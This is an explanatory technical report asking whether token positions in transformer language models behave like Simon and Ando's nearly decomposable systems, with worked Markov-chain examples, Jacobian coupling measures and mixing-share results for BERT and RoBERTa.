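# Token positions in transformers as weakly coupled blocks: what attention patterns show

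## Background: transformers, token positions and nearly decomposable systems

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each item in it. The design dates from 2017, and almost all large language models use it. In a language model, the items are tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. To write text, a program picks one token using these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

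A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token from the first layer to the last. Each layer changes all of the vectors, but attention is the only operation that carries information from one token's vector to another's. The other operations work on each vector separately.

In 1961 the economist Herbert Simon and his student Albert Ando studied systems whose variables interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. They showed that one can analyse each group's short-term behaviour as if the other groups did not exist, and describe the system's long-term behaviour with a single summary variable for each group. If the vectors in a transformer formed such groups, someone trying to explain a model's answer could study a few places in the text closely and summarise the thousands of others.

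### The grid of positions and layers

One can picture a transformer's computation as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each column is a *token position*, a place in the input sequence with its own vector at every layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses $x_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. Row zero holds the embeddings, which the model looks up in a learned table with one entry per vocabulary item. Information about token order enters either at row zero or inside attention, depending on the model.

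Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. The running vector at a position is called that position's *residual stream*. A course page from the Bau Lab, a university group that studies the internals of neural networks, traces this idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more learned matrix to get a score, or logit, for each vocabulary item. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities.

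Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum if we ignore the last rescaling step. Ferrando and colleagues split this sum into one part from the token's own embedding and one from each later operation that wrote to the final position. These parts include only direct contributions. What a layer writes at position 12 can affect the prediction at position 900 only if attention later carries it there.

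### How one layer updates a position

Attention runs as several *heads* in parallel. In each head, learned matrices turn the vector at a position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $i$'s query with the key of each position $j$ that it may read from. It divides these scores by the square root of the head's width and applies softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to add up to one. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then sums the positions' values, each multiplied by its weight, and another matrix maps the total back to the full width of the residual stream.

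The value matrix and the output matrix always act one after the other, so Ferrando and colleagues merge them into a single matrix $W_{OV}$. With $H$ heads in a layer, the whole update at position $i$ is

$$x_i^{l} \;=\; x_i^{l-1} \;+\; \sum_{h=1}^{H}\,\sum_{j\le i} a_{i,j}^{l,h}\; x_j^{l-1}\, W_{OV}^{l,h} \;+\; \mathrm{FFN}^{l}\!\left(x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l}\right)$$

Here $x_i^{l-1}$ is the old state, $a_{i,j}^{l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$, and $x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l}$ is the old state plus the attention sum. FFN is the feed-forward sublayer, which multiplies a vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

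The sum over $j$ includes $i$ itself, so a head can take content from the position it is updating. Only the terms with $j$ smaller than $i$ connect different positions. An *attention connection* is the link through which one head at one layer moves content from one position to another. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads each has about 72 million of these connections on an input of 1,000 tokens. In principle, softmax never gives an exact zero, so each connection carries at least a trace of content, and interaction between two positions is a matter of degree. The attention weight alone does not determine that degree, because some tokens (attention sinks) receive large weights but pass on little content.

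The feed-forward sublayer has no sum over $j$. It applies the same matrices at every position, and its only input is the vector at that position. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step that the equation omits, also uses only the entries of one vector. The result can still depend on many tokens, because attention has already moved information between positions. Arora (2022), in *Some intuitions about transformers*, compares the token positions to cells on the tape of a Turing machine. The feed-forward and normalisation steps alter each cell without using the other cells, but they can use whatever attention has already put there, which from the first layer onwards may come from anywhere earlier in the text.

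A transformer's depth limits how often it can move information between positions. Arora points out that a model with 12 layers has 12 occasions to do this, even if it has 144 heads, because the heads in each layer act at once. But information can move in several steps across layers. A head in layer 2 can copy something from position 3 to position 7, and a head in layer 5 can then carry it to position 20. Two positions with a negligible direct connection may therefore still affect each other through a third. Ferrando and colleagues expand a simplified model with one head in each of two layers and find four routes from the input to the logits. One bypasses both heads, two pass through a single head, and one passes through both. The number of routes grows quickly with more layers.

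### The causal mask and the KV cache

The condition $j \le i$ in the update equation is the *causal mask*. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. Without the mask, a model in training would copy the next token from the input instead of learning to predict it. Nearly all transformers that generate text have this mask. Some transformers built to analyse text omit it, so every position can read from every other.

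As a result, earlier positions can influence later ones, but not the reverse. Changing the fiftieth token can alter the vectors at position 50 and after, at any layer, but nothing at positions 1 to 49. In a table of influences with a row for each receiving position and a column for each sending position, every entry above the diagonal is zero, however large the entries below it are.

The mask also saves a lot of computation, because appending a new token leaves the vectors at all earlier positions unchanged and the program doesn't have to recompute them. The program stores the keys and values of earlier positions, for every layer, in the *KV cache*. It then computes a query, key and value for the new position, compares the query with the stored keys and mixes the stored values. Within a forward pass (one run through all the layers), the new position gets all its information about earlier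 text from this cache. The rest of the computation at the earlier positions, including the output of their feed-forward sublayers in the final layer, has no further effect on the new position.

### Nearly decomposable systems

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, worked with linear systems, in which a matrix $A$ turns the values of the variables at one step into their values at the next: $x(t+1) = A\,x(t)$. Suppose that the variables fall into *blocks*, groups that one treats as units, and that the matrix lists the members of each block next to one another. If every entry linking different blocks is zero, the matrix consists of squares along the diagonal with nothing outside them. The system is then completely decomposable, and really amounts to several systems that happen to share a page. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and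 Fitness Landscapes*, write the interesting case as

$$A = A^{*} + \varepsilon C$$

where $A^{*}$ is completely decomposable, $C$ is any matrix of the same size and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Such a system is *nearly decomposable*. Its blocks interact strongly inside and weakly, though not at zero strength, with each other. *Coupling* is the name for that second kind of interaction: the effect that changing one block's state has on another block's later state.

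Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explained the idea with a building. The outer walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. Some hours later, the cubicles within a room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building has one temperature. Simon's example matrix has eight cubicles in three rooms. The heat-flow coefficients are 100 between adjoining cubicles in the same room and 1 or 2 through the walls between rooms.

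In the short run, therefore, each room settles almost independently of the others. In the long run, a room depends on the other rooms only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures across the building. Replacing a block's many variables with one or a few summary variables like this is called *aggregation*.

The reason lies in the eigenvalues of the matrix. An eigenvector is a pattern of values that the matrix only rescales at each step, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.2 has practically vanished after five steps, while one with eigenvalue 0.99 has hardly changed. If the blocks are entirely separate and each conserves its own total, each block has one eigenvalue of exactly 1, for the pattern it settles into, and smaller eigenvalues for the internal differences that fade. Adding weak links between blocks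 changes the eigenvalues only slightly, so the internal differences still fade quickly. One eigenvalue stays at exactly 1, and the others that were 1 drop to just below it. These correspond to differences between blocks, which fade slowly. Counting the pattern whose eigenvalue stays at 1, there are as many slow patterns as blocks, so one variable per block is enough to track what remains.

### A four-state example

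A small Markov chain shows the numbers. A Markov chain moves at random among a set of states, with fixed probabilities, and the variables are the probabilities of finding it in each state. Let there be four states in two pairs, A1 with A2 and B1 with B2. At each step the chain stays where it is with probability 0.60, moves to the partner state with probability 0.38, and moves to each of the two outside states with probability 0.01:

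$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.60 & 0.38 & 0.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.38 & 0.60 & 0.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 & 0.60 & 0.38 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 & 0.38 & 0.60 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1, 0.96, 0.22 and 0.22. The first corresponds to the equilibrium, in which all four states have probability 0.25. At each step, the difference between the pairs is multiplied by 0.96, and the differences inside pair A and inside pair B are each multiplied by 0.22. A chain that starts in A1 develops as follows.

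| Step | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | A1 minus A2 | Pair A minus pair B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6000 | 0.3800 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.2200 | 0.9600 |
| 2 | 0.5046 | 0.4562 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 0.0484 | 0.9216 |
| 5 | 0.4541 | 0.4536 | 0.0462 | 0.0462 | 0.0005 | 0.8154 |
| 20 | 0.3605 | 0.3605 | 0.1395 | 0.1395 | below 0.0001 | 0.4420 |
| 100 | 0.2542 | 0.2542 | 0.2458 | 0.2458 | below 0.0001 | 0.0169 |

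After five steps, the difference inside the pair has shrunk to about 0.05 percent of its initial size, while the difference between the pairs is still at about 82 percent. A single step removes more than three quarters of the difference inside a pair, but the difference between the pairs takes 17 steps to halve.

From here on, a two-state chain, with states "in pair A" and "in pair B", can approximate the four-state chain. At each step it stays in the same pair with probability 0.98 and switches with probability 0.02, so its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.96. If it starts in pair A, the probability of being in pair A after five steps is 0.9077. Splitting this equally between the pair's two members gives 0.4538 each, close to the true values of 0.4541 and 0.4536.

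The powers of the matrix $P$ show the same thing for all starting points at once, and Hartfiel (1996) describes the theorem this way in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*. In the fifth power of $P$, the four entries of the upper left square are all about 0.454 and those of the upper right square are about 0.046. After five steps, the chain's position still depends on which pair it started in, but hardly at all on which member of that pair. By the hundredth power, even the pair makes little difference.

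The example is a doubly stochastic matrix, meaning that its rows and columns each sum to one. For such matrices, Meyer and Wessell (2010) show in *Stochastic Data Clustering* that the values within each block first become roughly equal and then drift together towards the uniform distribution. They use this result to find blocks in data by running a chain built from the data and grouping the members whose values move together.

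Meyer and Wessell also propose measuring how separate two blocks are by dividing the sum of the entries linking them by the sum of all entries in the matrix. For the given pairs, this is 0.08 divided by 4, or 0.02. Grouping A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 would give 0.39. They name no threshold below which a matrix counts as nearly separate, so the value is meaningful only in comparison with those for other groupings or matrices.

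Aggregation looks easier in this example than it usually is, because both members of pair A cross over with the same probability. The two-state chain therefore gives the pair totals exactly, from the first step. Suppose instead that A1 crosses with probability 0.04 and A2 never does, with their chances of staying put adjusted to match. The probability of leaving pair A is then 0.04 if the chain starts at A1 and zero if it starts at A2, so the summary figure of 0.02 is wrong at first in either case. After a few steps, the probability has spread almost evenly over the pair, whatever the start, which brings the probability of leaving to a little under 0.02 and makes the summary accurate.

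### What the theorems require

Shpak and colleagues identify when a system can be decomposed, so that each block is studied alone, and when it can be aggregated, so that each block is described by summary variables. At first the blocks run almost independently, but their internal states are still changing, so the system can be decomposed but not yet aggregated. Then both methods work. Once the effects of interactions between blocks have built up, the blocks can no longer be treated as independent, but the summary variables still work.

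The length of the middle period depends on how much error is acceptable. In the four-state example, with a tolerance of 10 percent, it runs from step 2 to step 5. The difference inside the pair is below 0.10 by step 2, and less than 0.10 of the probability has leaked into pair B by step 5. With a tolerance of 1 percent there is no middle period, because 2 percent has leaked out after a single step. If each outside probability is cut from 0.01 to 0.001 and the freed probability is added to that of moving to the partner state, the 1 percent tolerance gives a middle period from step 3 to step 5.

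Fisher and Ando (1962) show in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems* that for any standard of approximation short of exactness, some non-zero strength of coupling is weak enough to meet it. This result does not establish that the coupling in any particular system is that weak.

Besides weak links between blocks, Iwasaki and Bhandari's *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems* gives two conditions for one variable per block to suffice. Each block must have a single slowest pattern, and the slowest pattern of every block must be slower than all the remaining patterns of every block. Suppose a well-insulated wall divides a room in half. If the two halves took longer to reach the same temperature than some other room took to reach the temperature of the building, the second condition would fail and the divided room would need two thermometers.

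The summary can also be a total instead of an average. Iwasaki and Bhandari work through a model of four species in two pairs, where links within a pair are hundreds or thousands of times as strong as most links between the pairs. Once the fast changes are over, the first species makes up about 32 percent of its pair's total and the second about 68 percent, so the total is enough to calculate both.

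Fisher and Ando's second theorem covers systems in which influence runs mainly one way. They illustrate it with a numbered series of arms races. The weapons stocks of countries in one race may depend heavily on stocks in a lower-numbered race, but only weakly on stocks in a higher-numbered one. The matrix then has large entries below its diagonal squares and small ones above. Such a system is not close to completely decomposable, yet the conclusions are substantially the same, including that the variables within each set still come to move in proportion to one another.

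This is less surprising given that a matrix with only zeros above the square blocks on its diagonal has the same eigenvalues as those blocks, whatever lies below them. Because the links run one way, one can study the first race in isolation, but for a later race one has to take the earlier stocks as given inputs. The causal mask puts a transformer's positions in the same kind of one-way order, though the other conditions may not carry over.

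Both theorems concern linear systems. In *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, Fisher (1963) obtained similar long-run results for one class of non-linear systems, a model of prices in an economy. This gives some reason to look for similar results in other non-linear systems, but doesn't show that they hold there.

It is also unclear how common near-decomposability should be. Simon granted that almost no conceivable matrix has the property, but thought that natural and social systems often do. His own economic example needed a qualification, because consumption is strongly linked to most other sectors and so does not fit into any one block. Shpak and colleagues tested the idea on models of evolution and found the condition easy to satisfy when genes change by rare single mutations, but hard when they recombine. Rogers (1976), in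 *Aggregation and Decomposition in Population Projection*, observes that variables which always move together can be merged without error, but that the conditions for such perfect aggregation almost never hold in practice. The separation is therefore usually approximate and limited to some stretch of time. Weinberger, in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, accordingly treats the independence of two subsystems as relative to a time-scale. The pairs in the four-state chain, for example, are nearly independent over one step but thoroughly mixed over a hundred.

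### From rooms to token positions

In a transformer, the obvious candidate for a block is the state at one token position. Another is a *span*, a run of neighbouring positions such as a word, a sentence or a retrieved passage. Simon included books among his hierarchies, with chapters that divide into sections, paragraphs, sentences and words. But he also warned against relying on nearness to identify blocks. He argued that social groups should be found by looking at who interacts with whom, and that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over long distances. Attention allows them too, since a head can connect position 3 to position 900 as directly as to position 4.

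Layers would take the place of time steps, so the model's number of layers limits the number of steps. Over those steps, do the states at different positions develop mostly independently, and can a few summary variables then represent each state when later positions attend to it?

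## What it would mean for token positions to be weakly coupled blocks

Before we can say whether token positions in a real model are weakly coupled, we have to define what counts as an effect of one position on another and choose the layers over which to measure it.

### Coupling between two positions

Take the block for position $i$ to be its vectors from layer $l$ to some later layer $m$. The coupling from $j$ to $i$ is the change in $x_i^m$ that results from changing $x_j^l$ and leaving the other positions at layer $l$ alone. For small changes, it is the Jacobian block

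$$J_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{\partial x_i^{m}}{\partial x_j^{l}}$$

For each pair of token positions, a matrix holds the derivative of every entry of one position's vector with respect to every entry of the other's. When these matrices are arranged as blocks in a table, the diagonal blocks show how each position affects its own later state, and the other blocks show the couplings between positions.

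Computing a full block takes one backward pass (a run through the layers in reverse that computes derivatives) for every entry of the receiving vector. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which presents a method for tracing predictions back to input tokens, therefore computes only the effect along one chosen direction, such as the embedding of a candidate next token.

Within a single layer, $j$ can act on $i$ in two ways. A change in its value vector changes what the head moves, which adds $a_{i,j}W_{OV}$ to the block. A change in its key vector changes the attention weights. If $j$'s scaled score rises by a small amount $\delta$, the head's weighted average of values changes by $\delta\,a_{i,j}(v_j-\bar v_i)$, where $v_j$ is the value at $j$ and $\bar v_i$ is the average before the change. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*,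 call these the value channel and the key channel. Both are proportional to the attention weight, so a position that receives little attention has little effect.

That is only true of small changes. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 positions, with a weight of 0.001 on each, and replacing one word raises its scaled score by 7. The derivative predicts a new weight of about 0.008, but the actual weight is 0.52, because softmax exponentiates the scores. To measure the effect of a large change, one therefore has to overwrite the state at $j$, usually with a state the model computed on another input, and rerun the remaining layers. Two positions can look weakly coupled by the Jacobian but turn out strongly coupled under this kind of intervention.

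Over several layers, the coupling also includes effects that travel through third positions. Maiorca and colleagues write the Jacobian of a whole model as a product with one factor for each layer, and multiply it out. For a model with two layers, this gives

$$(I+J_2)(I+J_1)=I+J_1+J_2+J_2J_1$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from the residual stream. $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the contributions of the two layers, and each on its own represents direct connections. The product $J_2J_1$ represents two-step routes, which go from $j$ to some position $u$ at the first layer and from $u$ to $i$ at the second. Deeper models add longer products. If the matrices of two heads had random orientations relative to each other, a two-step route would be about $\sqrt{64/768}\approx 0.29$ times as strong as in the worst case, for heads of width 64 and vectors of 768 entries. But Maiorca and colleagues point out that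 trained heads that work in sequence are not randomly oriented, so we can't assume that indirect routes are weak.

### Sparse, weak, brief and low-dimensional coupling

The claim that positions interact little can mean four different things, which are useful for different purposes.

| Coupling | Meaning | What an analyst could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | A few connections carry most of the effect | List the positions that matter for an answer |
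| Weak | Changing the other position's state has a small effect | Ignore the other position |
| Brief | The effect enters at only a few layers | Study a position alone between those layers |
| Low-dimensional | The effect depends on a few numbers computed from the other position's state | Replace the other position with a summary |

None of these properties implies any of the others. Suppose the model at position 900 has to predict a name that appears at position 3, and one head at layer 9 copies the name by giving position 3 a weight of 0.98. This coupling is sparse and brief, since one connection at one layer carries nearly all of the information about the name. It is also very strong, because a different name at position 3 changes the answer. Anyone who treated position 900 as an isolated block would get the name wrong, though they could safely ignore almost every position other than 3.

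The values of a head of width 64 can carry at most 64 independent numbers from a vector of 768, because the rank of $W_{OV}$ is at most the head's width. This is a reduction, but Simon's building needed only one temperature per room. Also, 12 such heads, each reading a different part of the vector, could together pass on all 768 numbers.

A head might average the values of 1,000 tokens with equal weights to detect which language a text is in. Changing one token's value by one unit moves the average by 0.001, so each coupling is weak. But if all the values shift by one unit in the same direction, the average moves by a whole unit, compared with only about 0.03 if they shift in unrelated directions. An analyst who changed the tokens one at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

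The averaging head does allow aggregation, but the block is the whole span of 1,000 positions. With the attention weights fixed, the head's output depends on those positions only through their mean value, so the mean can replace them. Bousquet and Slotine (2015) make the same distinction in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*. They note that if the coupling is low-rank as well as weak, variables may act on other blocks only as a group, and that low rank depends on the pattern of connections, not their strength.

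Because weak effects add up, a coupling that is weak in a short text may not be weak in a long one. Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, builds an attention model from groups of three tokens. The model multiplies attention weights by 1 within a group and by a small factor $\varepsilon$ between groups, then rescales them to sum to one. If all scores are equal and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, each token takes about 1 percent of its content from outside its group when there are two groups, and about 91 percent when there are 1,001. To keep the coupling weak, $\varepsilon$ has to shrink as the number of groups grows, or each group has to attend to only a few others. Mireles James also describes a version that handles outside tokens in a separate head, which keeps their combined contribution bounded however many there are.

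### Which premises of the theorems carry over

Simon and Ando's results apply to a linear system that repeats the same step many times, with strong interaction inside blocks and weak interaction between them. A transformer only partly meets these conditions.

The residual stream makes the diagonal blocks large, because each layer adds to a position's existing vector. But the share of a position's original content shrinks with depth. If each of 24 layers kept 95 percent of a position's content and took 5 percent from elsewhere, only 29 percent of the original would remain at the end. Maiorca and colleagues measured each input token's influence across whole models, using derivatives of the output logits with respect to the input embeddings. The token at the predicting position accounted for a median of 22 to 48 percent of the total influence, depending on the model, so the other positions together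 usually had more influence than the position's own token. Between a fifth and a third of the influence came from more than 512 tokens back.

A large diagonal also does not imply strong interaction inside a block. In Simon's building, one temperature can describe a room because the temperatures of its cubicles soon even out. The residual connection, by contrast, preserves each entry of a position's vector separately. It is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1, so no pattern in the vector fades faster than any other. The feed-forward sublayers do make the entries interact, but they need not remove the differences between them. The residual connection is therefore a reason to expect positions to be fairly independent over a few layers, but not to expect a few numbers to summarise each one.

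A transformer's one-way influence makes it more like Fisher and Ando's arms races than Simon's building. The restriction is stricter in a transformer than in the arms races, because the causal mask blocks all influence from later positions on earlier ones. This rules out feedback loops between positions within a pass. But position 3 can still strongly affect position 900, so anyone studying a later position needs the earlier states, or good summaries of them, as inputs.

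The matrix in Simon and Ando's systems is fixed, but attention weights depend on the text. The coupling between positions 3 and 900 may be negligible in one document and decisive in another, so weak coupling is a property of a model on a particular input, or at most on a particular kind of input.

Layers usually have different weights too, so the groups that interact strongly in one layer may not do so in the next. For example, in the four-state chain from the background section, the difference between pair A and pair B is still at 92 percent of its initial size after two steps with the original matrix. Suppose the second step instead uses a matrix with the same numbers but different pairs, A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. Each matrix is nearly decomposable by itself, but the difference between pairs A and B falls to 21 percent after one step of each and to 4 percent after two steps of each. Each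 matrix quickly shrinks the differences that the other preserves, so no slow pattern is left for a summary variable to track.

Depth is also a problem, because the theorems describe blocks that have had enough steps to settle. Many transformers have only a few dozen layers, and the model computes its prediction from the last layer whether or not the blocks have settled.

### Non-linear systems and clustering tokens

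In later work, Bousquet and Slotine replace the assumption of linearity with *contraction*. A system contracts if its trajectories from any two starting states approach each other exponentially, so the effect of the starting state fades. If a block contracts at rate $r$ and the rest of the system disturbs it by at most $d$ at any moment, it eventually stays within about $d/r$ of the path it would have followed alone, up to a constant that depends on how one measures distance.

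Bousquet and Slotine's example is a building with two floors of two rooms each. An air-conditioning unit between the floors has its thermostats swapped, so it widens the temperature difference it should reduce. They calculate a critical coupling strength of about 0.20, below which they can guarantee that one average temperature per floor is a good approximation. In simulations at half that strength, the building behaved as predicted. At two and a half times the critical strength, it had several resting states that the approximation did not predict, and at five times it was often unstable.

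Token positions are in one respect easier to handle than these floors. Feedback between the floors caused the instability, and the causal mask prevents feedback between positions. Bousquet and Slotine also show that when one contracting system drives another and isn't influenced in return, the combined system contracts under fairly mild conditions. But each token position would first have to contract on its own, and the residual connection works against this by carrying differences forward. Without contraction, small disturbances can accumulate from layer to layer. Contraction isn't obviously desirable either, since a position that kept no trace of its starting state would lose the identity of its token.

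Other researchers have found that attention itself can make tokens settle quickly. They treat tokens as particles moving on a sphere, with depth as time and attention as the force between them. In *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024) study a simple version in which each token moves towards tokens that already resemble it. A parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply attention concentrates on the most similar ones. They prove that if the tokens start in sufficiently well-separated groups, each group shrinks almost to a point, and the groups then stay apart for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$. For almost all starting positions in three or more dimensions, all the tokens eventually merge.

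The clusters last so long because tokens attend only weakly to other clusters. As *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026) explains, the weight on another cluster falls exponentially with the difference in attention scores. If $\beta$ is 4 and two clusters lie at right angles, a token in the other cluster gets only about 2 percent of the weight of a token in the same cluster.

Geshkovski and colleagues simulated five tokens on a circle with $\beta=4$. Two tight clusters formed by about time 9 and stayed in place until about time 356. If one unit of time corresponds to one layer, a model with a few dozen layers would end well inside this period, when the clusters are nearly independent and easy to summarise. To study what happens later, Geshkovski and colleagues replace each cluster with a single weighted particle, which is aggregation in Simon and Ando's sense. *Anti Mode-Collapse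 in Mean-Field Transformer via Auxiliary Variables* (2026) has a similar theorem for attention that also depends on the distance between tokens in the text.

These results are the best theoretical evidence in this report that attention can produce nearly decomposable systems. But the blocks are groups of tokens with similar vectors, which may come from anywhere in the text, rather than single positions or spans. A cluster also becomes easy to summarise only because its tokens lose their differences, which a language model may need to tell one name from another.

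The particle models also leave out much of a transformer. Rigollet's (2025) overview of this research, *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, omits the feed-forward sublayers, multiple heads and the causal mask. As evidence of clustering in a trained model, he points to ALBERT, a transformer that analyses text, in which token vectors increasingly point in the same direction between the input and layer 48. However, ALBERT reuses the same weights at every layer, so it is closer to the theory than most models. The speed of clustering depends on where the model normalises its vectors. In a simplified case, the remaining differences between vectors shrink exponentially if the model normalises after attention, but only in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is time, if it normalises before attention, as GPT and LLaMA models do. Rigollet takes this as support for the practical view that normalising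 first makes better use of depth.

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, add the causal mask. They prove that under certain conditions tokens gather at two opposite points along the direction that the value matrix stretches most. Because the mask prevents later tokens from influencing earlier ones, they can take the tokens in order, assume that all the earlier ones have settled, and work out where the next one goes.

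However, the result applies in the limit of infinite depth and assumes, among other things, that the value matrix is symmetric. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that trained transformers are unlikely to meet their assumptions exactly. In one of their simulations, 64 tokens ended up mostly in two opposing clusters after passing through 5,000 blocks with shared weights. A model that reached the two-point state would be easy to summarise, because each token's vector could take only two values, but it would have lost nearly everything that distinguished one token from another.

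Without symmetry assumptions, tokens may never settle. Mireles James proves that three tokens can keep circling an ellipse, and finds strong numerical evidence that other weights produce chaos, in which tiny differences between starting states grow. Weak coupling doesn't reliably prevent chaos. When two chaotic groups shared a single head, the chaos persisted at a coupling strength of 0.001 but was replaced by a regular cycle at 0.1. With separate heads for inside and outside tokens, the pattern was reversed. Ordinary training doesn't force the attention matrices to be symmetric, so we can't assume a trained model settles as the clustering theorems describe.

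### When a summary can replace a position

Even if a position never settles, a few numbers may still capture everything about it that other positions use. For linear systems, Kreinovich and Shpak (2006), in *Aggregability is NP-Hard*, give an exact condition. Let the summary of each block $j$ be a weighted sum of its variables, with the weights in a vector $w_j$. The summaries are enough to predict one another if, for every pair of blocks, there is a number $\lambda_{ij}$ such that

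$$J_{i\leftarrow j}^{\top}\,w_i=\lambda_{ij}\,w_j$$

This means block $j$ can affect the summary of block $i$ only through the summary of $j$, so two states of $j$ with the same summary must have the same effect on the summary of $i$.

Kreinovich and Shpak also prove that finding suitable groups of variables is NP-hard, so probably no method can do it efficiently in every case. Finding the weights is easy once the groups are known. The transformer architecture already supplies the groups when each is a single token position, but when the groups are spans, someone still has to decide where each one begins and ends.

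Outside linear systems, one can put the requirement in causal terms. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines give a hypothetical example in which total cholesterol combines HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. A medium total can come from low HDL and high LDL, which gives a 0.8 probability of heart disease, or from high HDL and low LDL, which gives a probability of 0.1. Setting total cholesterol to medium is an *ambiguous manipulation* because its effect depends on how one does it. A randomised trial could easily miss this, since it would give a single figure for the effect of medium cholesterol, with no sign that a different treatment producing the same total might have the opposite effect.

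Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that both ways of reaching a medium total give a 0.3 probability of heart disease. Now the total has a determinate effect on heart disease and is a good enough summary for predicting it. But it still doesn't determine the risk of another disease in the example, which has a probability of 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high.

The same problem arises with a summary of a token position, because many different vectors can have the same summary. For example, we could describe the state at a noun by one number, for whether the noun is singular or plural. This works only if all the states that count as plural have the same effect on later positions, to within some tolerance.

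An *interchange intervention* can test this. The experimenter runs the model on one input, replaces the state at a chosen position and layer with the state from a run on another input, and then runs the remaining layers. For example, the first input might be "The dog near the gate", after which the model favours "is" over "are". The experimenter could replace the state at "dog" with the state at "cats" from one sentence, or with the state at "tables" from another. If the singular-plural number is an adequate summary, both replacements should shift the prediction towards "are" about equally, and substituting the state at another singular noun should have little effect. As in the cholesterol trial, a single replacement would not reveal the ambiguity, so the experimenter needs many nouns that share the same number but differ in other ways.

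A stricter version changes only the part of the vector that represents the proposed summary. If the summary is adequate, this should have the same effect as replacing the whole state. But the resulting mixture may be a state that no real input produces, and the model's response to such a state may not reflect its normal behaviour.

The result also depends on which later effect the experimenter measures. The singular-plural number might be enough to predict the choice between "is" and "are", but it would hardly be enough to predict whether the sentence later mentions fur or table legs.

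## Measuring how strongly one position acts on another

Jacobian blocks take a lot of compute, so most researchers instead run the model once, keep the vectors it computes, and split each position's new state into the parts that came from different positions.

The size of such a part is called a *contribution*. It isn't quite the same as a coupling, because the split treats the attention weights as fixed and so leaves out the key channel.

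### From attention weights to the mixing share

The simplest measure of what position $j$ contributes to position $i$ is the attention weight $a_{i,j}$. A head's weights add up to one, so if a head gives 0.1 to the position it is updating, the other positions together get 0.9. But the weights are a poor guide to what the head moves between positions. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that when a text has more tokens than the head's vectors have entries, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output. For a head of width 64 reading 1,000 positions, the weights can vary in at least 935 independent directions without changing the output.

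A better measure is the attention weight times the length of the vector it scales, $\|a_{i,j}\,x_j W_{OV}\|$. A token with a large weight then scores low if its transformed vector is short.

Neither measure includes the residual connection or layer normalisation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, include both in what they call the context-mixing ratio. This is the *mixing share*, the fraction of a position's update that comes from other positions:

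$$r_i=\frac{\|c_i\|}{\|c_i\|+\|s_i\|}$$

Here $c_i$ is the sum of what the heads bring in from other positions, and $s_i$ is the old state plus what the heads take from position $i$ itself. Both lengths are measured after layer normalisation.

The three measures can differ widely. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.7 to the first token, 0.2 to a noun and 0.1 to the position it is updating. The transformed vector has length 0.1 for the first token and length 2 for the other two. The updated position's old state has length 10, and for simplicity all the vectors point the same way, so their lengths add. The other positions supply 90 percent of the total by attention weight. By weighted length, they supply 0.47 and the position itself supplies 0.2, so their share is 70 percent. Including the residual connection raises the position's own contribution to 10.2 and lowers the others' share to about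 4 percent.

### Mixing shares in BERT and RoBERTa

Kobayashi and colleagues applied these measures to BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers that analyse text and have no causal mask. They used 992 pairs of consecutive Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 122 tokens per pair, and calculated the share for each token at each layer.

| What the measure includes | BERT-base: mean (range) | RoBERTa-base: mean (range) |
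|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% (45.0 to 100) | 95.8% (3.8 to 100) |
| Weights times vector length | 85.2% (4.9 to 100) | 84.4% (13.8 to 100) |
| The same, plus the residual connection | 22.3% (2.0 to 65.7) | 19.6% (1.8 to 69.9) |
| The same, plus layer normalisation | 18.8% (1.3 to 61.3) | 16.2% (1.5 to 73.4) |

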